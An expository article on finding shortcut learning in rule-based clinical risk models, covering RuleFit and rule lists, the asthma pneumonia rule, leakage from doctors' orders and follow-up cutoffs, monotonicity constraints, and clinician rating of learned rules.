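# Detecting shortcut learning in rule-based clinical risk models

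## Rule-based risk models and what a shortcut is

A clinical risk model uses facts in a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have some outcome, such as a stroke within a year or death in hospital. Researchers built many of the older models by hand. The CHADS₂ score, for people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or similar event. Software builds newer models by searching thousands of records for patterns, and some of it writes those patterns as if-then rules that a clinician can read.

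A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in one set of records for reasons that have little to do with illness, such as how one hospital treats a certain group of patients, how its staff code a diagnosis, or which tests they leave out. The pattern fails once those circumstances change. Screening a rule-based model for shortcuts means looking for rules based on such patterns before anyone relies on the model.

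### Rules, conditions and coverage

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) is a study of deaths in intensive care in which clinicians rated learned rules. A typical rule from the paper is age above 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and Glasgow Coma Scale below 10. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how responsive a patient is, from 3 for no response to 15 for fully awake. Each of the rule's three tests is a condition. The rule applies only to patients who meet all three conditions, and its value is 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else.

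The coverage of a rule is the share of patients it applies to, and its empirical risk is the share of those patients who have the outcome. If 300 of 10,000 patients meet the three conditions and 120 of them die, coverage is 3% and empirical risk is 40%. Adding a condition to a rule cannot increase its coverage. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* (Yang, van der Meijden et al., 2025) points out that a rule should be specific enough to describe a distinct group but still cover enough patients to estimate their risk reliably. One rule is rarely enough for a whole hospital, so a model consists of a rule set, which includes all its rules and the weights or order by which it combines them.

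### How RuleFit builds a rule set

Gennatas and colleagues generated their rules with RuleFit, a three-step algorithm that Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008).

RuleFit first grows many small decision trees by boosting. A decision tree splits patients by one variable at a time into final groups called leaves. For example, it might split patients by age at 75, then split the older group by blood pressure at 80. Boosting starts with the same prediction for every patient and adds trees one at a time. Each new tree is fitted to a random part of the training patients and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees. In Friedman and Popescu's experiments, multiplying each tree's contribution by about 0.01 worked best.

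The algorithm then turns the trees into rules by joining the splits along each path from root to leaf with "and". Gennatas and colleagues describe only these full paths, but in the original algorithm every node except the root yields a rule. A path that ends in the three-condition rule above therefore also produces the rules "age above 75" and "age above 75 and systolic pressure below 80", so short rules are a normal by-product. A tree with t leaves gives 2(t − 1) rules, so 500 trees of six leaves give 5,000 candidates. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (Fokkema, 2017) describes a later implementation that limits trees to a depth of three by default, so its rules have at most three conditions.

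In the last step a lasso regression decides which candidates stay. The prediction is a weighted sum:

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + a_K r_K(x)

Here x is the patient's data, r_k(x) is 1 if rule k applies and 0 if it does not, a_k is the weight of the rule, and a₀ is a baseline. The lasso picks the weights that make the following total as small as possible over the training patients:

Σᵢ L(yᵢ, F(xᵢ)) + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_K|)

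The first part measures how badly the predictions F(xᵢ) fit the real outcomes yᵢ. The second part is the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A rule gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than its weight adds to the penalty. Most rules do not, so their weights are exactly zero. Friedman and Popescu report that typically about 10% of rules have nonzero weights. In the intensive-care study, 126 of about 2,000 did. The penalty is also larger for rare rules, because a rule that applies to 1% of patients needs about five times the weight of a rule that applies to half of them to have the same importance in the model.

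For a yes/no outcome, the weighted sum F is usually the logarithm of the odds, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−F)). In an invented example, a baseline of −2.0 gives a risk of 12%. If a rule with weight 1.2 applies, the sum rises to −0.8 and the risk to 31%. If a protective rule with weight −0.5 also applies, the risk falls to 21%.

A rule's weight is distinct from its empirical risk. The lasso fits all the weights together, so a rule whose patients often die may carry almost no weight if an overlapping rule already accounts for those deaths. Friedman and Popescu note that a variable on which the outcome does not depend can become useful to the model once someone removes an important variable correlated with it. Deleting a rule and refitting the rest can therefore lead the model to use a correlated rule in its place. The formula also does not distinguish a medical cause from an accident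 of record-keeping, since the lasso favours any rule that helps predict the outcome in the training data.

### Rule lists and unordered rule sets

RuleFit adds up all the rules that apply, whereas a rule list has a fixed order and the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, learned such a list as an alternative to CHADS₂ from 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 14% had a stroke within a year. One of their lists starts by giving patients over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body a stroke risk of 58.9%. The next rules cover, in order, remaining patients with a cerebrovascular disorder (47.8%), a transient ischaemic attack or "mini-stroke" (23.8%), a narrowed or blocked carotid artery without infarction (15.8%), and altered consciousness at an age over 60 (16.0%).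 Anyone left who is 70 or younger gets 4.6%, and everyone else gets 8.7%.

The rule for people aged 70 or younger applies only to those who matched none of the five earlier rules, although read alone it seems to cover the whole age group. For example, an earlier rule assigns a 65-year-old with a past mini-stroke a risk of 23.8%. To judge a rule in a list, a reader has to remember that it applies only when every rule above it does not.

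Many rule sets described as unordered have the same problem in a less visible form. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) illustrates it with flight delays. One rule gives flights in winter snow a 72% chance of delay, another gives evening departures from large hubs 35%, and an evening flight from a large hub in winter snow meets both. Several existing methods rank the rules, for instance by accuracy, and use the higher-ranked one. If that is the snow rule, the evening rule has an unprinted exception for flights in winter snow. Truly unordered rule sets instead predict the share of delayed flights among all those that meet either rule. Each rule keeps its printed meaning, and the learning procedure favours rule sets in which overlapping rules give similar risks.

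Yang and colleagues applied this method to readmission to intensive care. Their data came from Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands and covered adult admissions between January 2011 and January 2020. The outcome was a return to the intensive or medium care unit within seven days of discharge to a ward. The method produced five rules from 550 variables per patient.

| Conditions | Readmitted | Patients (coverage) |
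|---|---|---|
| Highest urea of the stay at least 12.1; median breathing rate in the last 24 hours at least 23.5 | 22.3% | 494 (5.1%) |
| Longest clotting time (APTT) of the stay at least 43.1; mean urea at least 16.338 | 19.9% | 548 (5.6%) |
| Mean white-cell count in the last 24 hours at least 20.81 | 16.2% | 464 (4.8%) |
| At least 6 potassium measurements in the first 24 hours; not admitted after cardiothoracic surgery | 13.1% | 1,979 (20.3%) |
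| At least 2 platelet measurements in the first 24 hours; last urea below 9.2; admitted after cardiothoracic surgery | 1.9% | 3,922 (40.3%) |
| None of the five rules applies | 5.9% | 3,220 (33.1%) |

The coverage figures are shares of the 9,737 training patients. The patient numbers add up to 10,627 because some patients meet more than one rule.

### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of patients whose outcome the model predicts correctly, is misleading when the outcome is rare. Yang and colleagues count 852 readmissions among 12,172 patients, which is 7.0% (they report 6.71%). A model that predicts nobody will be readmitted would be 93% accurate but would identify none of the patients who are.

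Balanced accuracy repairs this by averaging two shares: the share of patients with the outcome whom the model identifies, and the share of patients without it whom the model clears. The empty model above scores 50%. The Matthews correlation coefficient summarises all four kinds of result, namely true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN), in one number between −1 and 1, where 0 is no better than chance:

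MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients return to intensive care, and a model predicts readmission for 150 patients, 40 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 86%, lower than the empty model's. Its balanced accuracy is 72.7% and its Matthews coefficient is 0.32, both well above chance.

Unlike these three measures, the AUC does not need a cut-off above which a predicted risk counts as "yes". It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, and its chance level is 0.5. Because it depends only on ranking, a model can have a good AUC even if all its predicted risks are too high. A model with a respectable AUC can also produce many false alarms, so studies of rare outcomes often add the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level equals the frequency of the outcome. Huang, Talwar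 and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults*, fitted a RuleFit-type model to records of 372,293 pneumonia patients, 12.97% of whom returned to hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.6591 and a precision-recall area of 0.2146, against a chance level of about 0.13.

By these measures, rule models perform reasonably well compared with models that nobody can read. Huang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.6606 from XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, which is a negligible advantage over their rule model. The stroke lists averaged 0.756, better than CHADS₂ at 0.721 and a little behind random forests (averages of many large trees) at 0.774. In the intensive-care study, Gennatas and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 74.4% for RuleFit and 67.3% for a random forest. The five Leiden rules were further behind, at 0.705 against 0.752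 for XGBoost, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.666 to 0.746 and 0.716 to 0.785).

### Shortcuts, hidden confounders and shifted tests

The figures above all come from same-source tests, in which the researchers trained on a random part of their own data and tested on the rest. From here on, "validation accuracy" means accuracy in a same-source test. A shifted test uses patients from another hospital, patients from a later period, or records that were coded differently.

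*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a way of solving a prediction task that works on the training data and on new cases from the same source, but fails when the data change. In ordinary overfitting, the solution works on the training data but already fails on new cases from the same source. In the paper's toy example, a neural network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the other two corners. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their positions.

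"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" cites a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. Similarly, a shortcut in an if-then rule is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the data at hand but fails when treatment, coding or the patient population changes.

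A shortcut often results from a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influences both a rule's conditions and the outcome, or how staff record them. In the Leiden data, do-not-resuscitate and do-not-intubate orders may be one. Yang and colleagues had no information on these orders, and they warn that patients who have them do not return to intensive care, however ill they become. Staff may plausibly also take fewer blood samples from these patients, though the study did not examine this. If so, the orders would affect the measurement counts in two of the five rules as well as the outcome.

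### What readable rules offer

The case for rule-based models is that people can inspect every rule before deployment, as Gennatas and colleagues stress. The work is modest because there are 126 rules to read, compared with 24,508 cases in the data set. Rules are also easy to test one at a time. Another hospital can find its own patients with high urea and fast breathing, calculate what percentage return to intensive care, and compare it with 22.3%. A black-box model's prediction for one patient does not itself define a group that a hospital could check this way.

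A readable rule can still be unsound. Two of the Leiden rules depend on how often staff measured something, regardless of the result. In a clinical note on the potassium rule, Yang and colleagues reasonably suggest that frequent blood tests may reflect an unstable patient. But the number of tests also depends on local routine. In a unit that takes six potassium readings from every patient, the rule would pick out nearly all patients without cardiothoracic surgery. The random split of one hospital's data cannot show whether that matters. Plainly worded rules can also be misread. The rule for surgical patients requires two or more platelet measurements, which the paper's table annotates as frequent, but the text describes the same group as having a low number of them. The researchers did not study how clinicians would respond to the rules, and they say such a study is necessary before deployment.

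So clinicians or, more recently, language models that can also write rules have to judge each rule against medical knowledge. Spotting rules that look odd is not enough, because a rule that surprises a doctor may be either a shortcut or a true regularity that the doctor did not know. Geirhos and colleagues remark that agreement with human reasoning is not always the aim in medicine, because one may want a model that improves on it.

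## How shortcuts enter rules and why validation accuracy misses them

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, an American research project tested several kinds of model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of them, a program that learns if-then rules, produced a rule that gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. The rule matched a real pattern in the records, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their risk fell below the average. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

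A model that sent asthmatic patients home because of this rule would have denied them the treatment on which the rule depended. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one of its data sets. The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and could have corrected that, for example by retraining them without the asthma variable. But nobody could tell what else the networks had learned, so the team chose logistic regression. That model also treated asthma as protective, but the team could easily correct this by setting the weight for asthma to zero or making it positive.

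### Tracing the rule to the original papers

This account dates from two decades after the events, and the project's own publications support it only in part. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner, which used records of 14,199 pneumonia inpatients from a database of 78 hospitals, collected between July 1987 and December 1988. One program generated a large pool of rules, and a second picked a subset that kept the misclassification cost low. The error with the highest cost was classifying a patient who died as low-risk. Asthma was among the 47 inputs, but the paper prints only two rules, both as illustrations. One predicts low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5, and the other predicts high risk for anyone with a systolic blood pressure below 60.

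*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including the rule learner, on the same patients. Asthma was again an input. The paper's table of the variables in each model leaves out the rule learner because it had built several models with different variables.

The rule does not come from the project's later paper, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used different data on 2,287 patients from five institutions in the United States and Canada. Its rule learner produced 35 rules using 22 variables. Asthma was available to the program but was not among the variables it used. The paper also defined the outcome more broadly, to include deaths, severe complications, and admissions to intensive care for respiratory failure,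 cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. An asthmatic patient who survived because of intensive care could therefore still count as having a bad outcome, which would weaken any pattern that made asthma look protective.

The claim that a rule learner found the pattern first therefore rests on Caruana's account. He co-authored both the 1997 and the 2005 paper, so the account is first-hand, but no published rule supports it. There is stronger evidence for the pattern itself. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, kept the original split into training and test sets, and fitted a generalized additive model. This model is readable but not rule-based. It adds up a separate risk curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. With this pattern still in it, the model had an AUC of 0.8576, the highest of the five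 methods they tried.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause, but they say this needs further investigation. In a 2017 abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana adds that the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team did not notice those patterns at the time. Reading a rule set can reveal only the shortcuts it contains, and a different model fitted to the same records may contain others.

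The explanation for the asthma pattern is a clinical judgement. None of the 46 inputs used in 2015 records treatment, so the model could not separate asthmatic patients who went to intensive care from those who did not. The database also covers only patients admitted to hospital. If doctors admitted people with milder pneumonia when they had asthma, the asthmatic patients in the database would have been less ill to begin with, which could have contributed to the pattern.

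### Why a random split confirms the rule

Suppose that a rule R covers a group of patients, and that some unrecorded factor, such as intensive care, can take several states h. The rule's empirical risk is then

P(death | R) = Σₕ P(h | R) × P(death | R, h)

In each product, the first term is the share of covered patients in state h and the second is the risk of death among those patients. The empirical risk is therefore the average of the risks in each state, weighted by these shares. Intensive care follows from asthma and does not cause it, so it is not strictly a hidden confounder here, but the arithmetic is the same as it would be for a confounder.

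Suppose, with made-up numbers, that asthmatic patients with pneumonia have a mortality of 5% with intensive care and 25% without it. If 90% of the patients covered by the rule receive intensive care at one hospital, the rule's empirical risk there is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. If only 10% receive it at a second hospital, the empirical risk is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 25% = 23%. About 11% of all patients in the pneumonia data died, so asthma would look protective in the first hospital and dangerous in the second, even though its biology is the same in both. Asthma starts to look dangerous when the share of covered patients in intensive care falls below 70%.

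If 1,000 covered patients from the first hospital are split at random, with 700 for training and 300 for testing, about 630 of the training patients and 270 of the test patients will have had intensive care, which is 90% of each group. The risk under the rule is therefore about 7% in both groups, and the test result matches the training result. A larger test set would reduce the chance error around 7%, but a patient whom the model sends home has a risk of 25%, and pooling more patients from this hospital would not reveal that. Gennatas and colleagues complain more generally that researchers often take good results on test data from the same source as evidence of real knowledge.

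The early papers show how reassuring such a test can look. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of no more than about 1% among patients whom a model classified as low-risk. One of the rule sets that Ambrosino and colleagues tested classified 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died, just under 1%. But all 1,521 had been in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge assuming that such patients would do no worse at home, and they planned to check this on data that included outpatients.

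The 2005 study did include outpatients, but it still needed the assumption. Its best model, a neural network, recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients. Five of them (1.3%) had a bad outcome, compared with 1.8% of the patients whom doctors had treated at home. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues say they do not know what would have happened to those patients at home. They consider the assumption more plausible because the model recommends home treatment only for patients with a very low risk. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because a group whose risk is low because of its treatment can also meet the threshold. They also cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the output of a mortality model reduced hospital resource use without harming patients. That is better evidence, though the trial used a different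 model and left the decision to the clinicians.

Testing the model at another hospital exposes the asthma rule as a shortcut only if that hospital treats asthmatic patients differently. The original records came from 78 hospitals, so sending these patients to intensive care was probably widespread, and data from another hospital might well have shown the same pattern.

The hidden factor can be a treatment, but it can also be the way data were recorded, as with the miscoded coma scores and filled-in oxygen values in the intensive-care dataset that Gennatas and colleagues used.

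### Clinicians' suspicions and orders

A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders blood tests, an ECG and perhaps a monitored bed. These orders are in the record before any result, and they predict a bad outcome because they reflect the doctor's suspicion, which is the hidden factor in this case.

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) measured how well a model can predict outcomes from such traces alone. They trained deep learning models, which are not rule-based, on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. One version used only demographic data, the next added what was known at admission, and the last added the charges from the first day in hospital. A charge shows that staff ordered something but not the result. With first-day charges, the models had an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay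 and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These figures are close to published ones for models that use the full electronic record, including test results and vital signs.

An AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital is therefore no evidence that a model has learned anything about physiology. Similar AUCs do not prove that the full-record models also rely on doctors' orders, because two models can reach the same AUC with different information. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their figures as a benchmark that a model has to beat before it guides decisions about individual patients. They also found that, on heart-attack patients, the general models did significantly worse than models trained only on such patients. This fits with the general models relying on doctors' decisions, since much of their AUC may come from telling diagnoses apart, which the doctor has already done by the time the charges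 appear.

Orders can also be harmless as inputs. If a hospital only wants to predict how many beds it will need next week, it hardly matters whether the prediction comes from a blood value or from a doctor's worry. Orders become a problem when the model is meant to give the doctor new information, or when ordering habits change.

Rule learners can pick up the same signal wherever the inputs include counts of tests or flags for missing values, as in the Leiden rule about six or more potassium measurements. The pneumonia data contain a less obvious example. In the 2015 additive model, patients with a blood urea of zero had a reduced risk. Nobody's urea is actually zero, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who seemed healthy. That may be right, but Cooper and colleagues explained in 1997 that the database enters a zero both when a value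 is normal and when the medical record does not mention it. The low risk could therefore come from normal results, unordered tests, or both. Heart rate has the same defect on a larger scale, with a zero for 91% of patients. A rule such as "urea below 1" would do well in a same-source test because the test patients have the same zeros, but it would apply to no one in a hospital that records normal values.

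### Codes and measurements from after the decision

Some variables in a finished hospital record, such as length of stay and total cost, do not exist yet when a doctor needs the prediction. The 2005 pneumonia study therefore excluded both as inputs and used them only as extra quantities for its neural network to predict during training.

Diagnosis codes are easier to overlook because they look like medical history. Hospitals commonly assign the codes for an admission after discharge, when a coder can read the whole chart. A code for kidney failure may therefore describe a condition present on arrival or a complication on the fifth day. Suppose a rule gives patients with a code for cardiac arrest a 70% risk of dying in hospital. If the arrest happened during the stay, the code partly records the outcome the rule is meant to predict. The rule will easily pass a test on patients from the same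 source, because their codes also come from completed charts. But newly arrived patients don't have this code in their charts yet, so the rule applies to none of them. Developers can avoid this problem by using only codes from earlier admissions, or only codes reliably marked as present on arrival.

Models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, have a similar timing problem. Once a doctor has taken blood cultures and started antibiotics, those orders are in the record and a model can use them to predict sepsis. In a retrospective test the prediction counts as correct, although it comes too late to help. A fair test would score only the predictions made before treatment began.

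Ordinary measurements can also be taken too late. The pneumonia models were meant to help a doctor decide on admission, but Cooper and colleagues' 1997 paper describes its inputs as the most abnormal findings of the first 48 hours in hospital. This casts doubt on one of the two rules that Ambrosino and colleagues printed, which came from the same database. The rule includes a systolic pressure below 60, an alarming sign, but if the reading dates from the second day, it may come from a patient who was already dying, and it is little evidence of how well the rule would work in the emergency department. A clinician reading the rule would not detect this, because the rule is medically sound, and neither would a same-source test, because the test patients' values come from the same 48 hours. The 2005 study avoided the problem by using the first vital signs and laboratory values available after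 the patient arrived.

### Follow-up time

Researchers who predict an event years ahead must also decide what to do with patients they have not observed for long enough. Suppose a breast cancer study ends in January 2026 and its model predicts cancer within five years of a scan. A woman scanned in 2018 is a case if she had cancer by 2023 and a control if she did not. A woman scanned in 2023 is a case if she had cancer by the end of the study, but she cannot be a control if she did not, because nobody knows yet whether she will stay free of cancer until 2028. In a test that compares cases with controls, every woman scanned in 2023 is therefore a case, and any input that reveals the year of the scan appears to predict cancer.

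Xu, Dai and colleagues call this administrative-cutoff leakage in *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026). They first reproduced it in a simulation with 10,000 records dated from 2018 to 2025 and a study end in 2026, so 57% of the records were too recent to have five years of follow-up. Some inputs revealed the date, but none was related to the outcome, so a model's true AUC should be 0.5. For five-year predictions, two models that predict risk at fixed time points had AUCs of 0.74 and 0.73, but a Cox model, the standard statistical model for the time until an event, stayed near chance at 0.45.

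A second simulation was closer to hospital practice, where staff record a cancer whenever they diagnose it but can confirm that a patient is still free of cancer only when she comes back. Recent patients without cancer therefore have especially short records. In this simulation, all three models had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.82.

The researchers then trained neural networks on 25,511 real mammograms, taken from 8,702 women between January 2013 and August 2020. Follow-up in the original data ended in August 2020. For five-year predictions, the scan date alone had an AUC of 0.96, and the network had 0.86, although it received only the images. A separate network could estimate the year from an image with an AUC of 0.83. When the researchers extended follow-up to August 2025, the AUC of the date fell to 0.55 and that of a newly trained network to 0.68. They had tested both the original and the newly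 trained network in the usual way, on a random 30% of the women.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.68 reflects more than the leak, because the second network was trained on different labels and the test had many more controls. A more direct check compares pairs of scans with the same outcome and similar follow-up. The first network gave the later scan the higher risk in 58% of these pairs and the second in 49%, where 50% would mean no bias. The first network therefore had only a moderate bias towards recent scans, and part of its apparent accuracy probably came from the choice of controls.

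None of these models was rule-based. An if-then rule cannot read a date from the texture of an image, but it can use other indications of date in a table of patient data. For example, if a hospital replaced one blood test with another in 2022, a condition on the new test also selects recent patients. A rule with that condition could show a high risk of cancer or death only because recent patients without the event were excluded from the calculation. Clinicians would have little reason to object to the rule, especially if the new test is medically relevant.

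Researchers can check for this problem before learning any rules by calculating the AUC of the record date alone. If it is well above 0.5, either the risk really changed over the years or the follow-up is uneven. For an n-year prediction, Xu and colleagues recommend at least n years of possible follow-up after the latest record. In their second simulation, this lowered the AUC of one fixed-time model from 0.81 to 0.51. Leaving out the records from the last five years lowered it only to 0.63, because the later of the remaining patients still had shorter confirmed follow-up. Reweighting the patients, a common statistical correction for incomplete follow-up, left it at 0.78.

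## Asking clinicians whether a rule fits medical knowledge

A learned rule can conflict with medical knowledge by getting the direction of an effect wrong, as the asthma rule did. It can also get the size of an effect wrong even when the direction is right, for instance by adding only one percentage point to the risk of death for patients in a deep coma. Or it can use a variable that should be unrelated to the outcome. Gennatas and colleagues mention a data set in which colon cancer screening and abnormal breast findings were highly correlated with the risk of stroke, for no apparent clinical reason.

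Software can check the direction of a rule's effect once someone has recorded whether each variable should raise or lower risk. Judging the size of the effect requires a person who knows roughly how ill such patients are. Irrelevance is the hardest to establish, because hospital care links many things that are biologically unrelated. For example, people who attend cancer screening may also be more likely to have their strokes diagnosed.

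### Monotonicity constraints

A monotonicity constraint is a formal statement about direction. It requires that the predicted risk never falls (or never rises) as one variable increases while all the others stay the same. *Explanations for monotonic classifiers* describes this as a frequent requirement in practical uses of machine learning. For a variable j that may only raise the risk, the constraint is

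F(x) ≤ F(x′) whenever x′ⱼ > xⱼ and x′ equals x in every other variable.

In a weighted sum of rules, such as the one RuleFit produces, a reader can check rule by rule that the predicted risk never falls as age rises. A rule with a positive weight passes if its condition on age has the form "age above c", and a rule with a negative weight passes if the form is "age at or below c". If every rule that mentions age passes, the constraint holds for the whole model, because as age rises, rules that raise the risk can only start to apply and rules that lower it can only stop applying.

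A rule that clinicians find implausible may still be harmless. For example, a model might give "age 80 or below" a weight of 0.3 and "age above 80" a weight of 0.5. Read alone, the first rule implies that being 80 or younger raises risk. But together the rules add 0.3 for patients up to 80 and 0.5 for older patients, so the predicted risk rises with age, as it should. Developers should therefore check the rules' combined effect before deleting one because its direction seems wrong.

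Some variables have no single direction of risk to check. Heart rate and body temperature are dangerous when either very low or very high. There is no physiological reason for risk to rise or fall with the number of potassium measurements taken in a day.

Developers can also build the constraint into the learning. *Rule Learning with Monotonicity Constraints* (Kotlowski and Slowinski, 2009) adjusts the training data to fit the constraints and then generates rules from the adjusted data. An older approach leaves the data unchanged and restricts the conditions the program can choose from. Its inventors also asked doctors what they thought of the result.

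### Neurologists and the dementia rules

In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) worked on screening for early dementia. Their records came from an American registry for Alzheimer's disease and contained each patient's age, sex, years of education and answers to two short cognitive tests. Patients have to give the date, for example, or repeat a name and address and recall them a few minutes later. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold.

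The team used a rule learner called FOCL, which builds each rule one condition at a time and then arranges the rules in a list. One list, learned from 300 records, began with two rules that count errors as evidence that a patient is normal. The first classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. The second did the same for patients over 86 who had needed more than two repetitions to recite the address.

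To prevent this, the user specifies whether high values of each numeric variable suggest that a patient is impaired or normal. Conditions for identifying normal patients can then test only whether the number of recall errors is below a threshold, and conditions for identifying impaired patients can test only whether it is above a threshold. For yes/no variables, the user lists the answers that may count as evidence for each class. FOCL discards conditions that violate these constraints, then picks the best of the rest.

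Pazzani and colleagues ran the program 50 times, each time with 210 patients for training and 105 for testing. Accuracy was 90.7% with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained lists had 4.65 conditions on average, and nearly half of these (2.13) contradicted medical knowledge. When the team reversed every constraint, so that old age, for instance, could count only as a sign of health, accuracy was still 88.1%. Accuracy on patients from the same source as the training data is evidently a poor guide to whether the conditions in a rule make sense.

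Violations arise partly because FOCL chooses the later conditions of a rule using only the few patients who meet the earlier ones. In such a small group, a misdiagnosis or a lucky guess at the day of the week can make a useless condition look informative. Consistent with this, when the team left out the step that shortens the rules, the lists averaged 18.63 conditions and 12.13 violations, or about two violations for every three conditions. Pazzani and colleagues also point out that several conditions are often equally informative, and without constraints, nothing makes the program choose the one a doctor would accept.

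For the survey, the team learned 16 lists with constraints and 16 without, from random samples of 200 patients. Two neurologists received the lists on separate sheets in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one in screening. The first neurologist, who had worked on the project for about a year, gave the unconstrained lists an average of 3.25 and the constrained ones 5.56. The second, who had no connection with the project and did not know its aim, gave them 0.25 and 2.38. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The number of violations in a list correlated negatively with willingness, at 0.433 for the first neurologist and 0.623 for the second (the paper omits the minus signs). The correlations for the number of conditions were weaker, at 0.208 and 0.020.

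The independent neurologist's 2.38 out of 10 is still close to a refusal. A constrained list printed in the paper may explain why. Its last rule classifies people with more than 17 years of education as normal, even though they have already failed to qualify as normal on the memory and attention questions. The rule follows the direction the team had declared, since dementia becomes less likely with more education, but few doctors would let a long education outweigh failed questions. Even the direction is debatable here, because well-educated people usually do better on such tests, so the same number of errors may be more worrying in a professor than in someone who left school at twelve. A constraint holds all other variables constant, but a doctor who declares a direction may be thinking of the variable on its own.

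The same three researchers extended the work in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, a 2001 journal article that went online in 2018. They added a second data set, on the risk of intellectual disability. Again, the constrained rules were at least as accurate, and the experts were on average more willing to use them. However, willingness to use a rule measures trust in it, and a trusted rule may still fail at another hospital.

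### How EAML collects clinicians' judgements

Gennatas and colleagues designed expert-augmented machine learning (EAML), a procedure that tests the size as well as the direction of a rule's effect. Clinicians rate the learned rules, and the method then removes or down-weights those whose ratings don't match the data.

The data came from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive care patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2008. The team used 24,508 cases with 17 variables each. For physiological variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, they took the worst value from the first 24 hours. RuleFit produced 126 rules from these data for predicting death in hospital.

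Fifteen hospital and intensive care doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, then rated the rules on a website and were each paid 100 dollars. The website showed the rules one at a time, in random order. It displayed two lines of figures, one for the patients covered by the rule and one for all patients, instead of the bare conditions. For example, the condition "age at or below 73.65" appeared as a median age of 56.17 with a range from 16.01 to 73.65. The clinicians judged how belonging to the group affects the risk of death compared with the whole sample: highly decrease (1), moderately decrease (2), no effect (3), moderately increase (4) or highly increase (5).

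The clinicians did not see the empirical risk. If they had, many would probably have looked for reasons why it was right, and the asthma rule shows how easy it is to find one.

All fifteen clinicians rated all 126 rules, taking 41 minutes on average (standard deviation 19), or about 20 seconds per rule. Together they spent about ten hours. Larger rule sets take longer to rate. *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* describes a newer warning system for intensive care, with 389 rules left for experts after the lasso step. At the same pace, each expert would need a little over two hours.

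### Rank disagreement

A score from 1 to 5 and a mortality in percent are on different scales, so Gennatas and colleagues compare ranks. They average the fifteen scores for each rule and rank the rules from the lowest perceived risk to the highest. They then rank the same rules by empirical risk. The rank disagreement is

ΔRank = Rank by empirical risk − Rank by clinicians' estimates

A negative value means that the clinicians thought the patients were in more danger, relative to the other groups, than the data suggest. The preprint's results section defines ΔRank as above, but its methods section reverses the subtraction. The table of disputed rules fits the definition in the results section, because the rules whose risk the clinicians overestimated have negative values there. Gennatas and colleagues published the final article in *PNAS* in February 2020.

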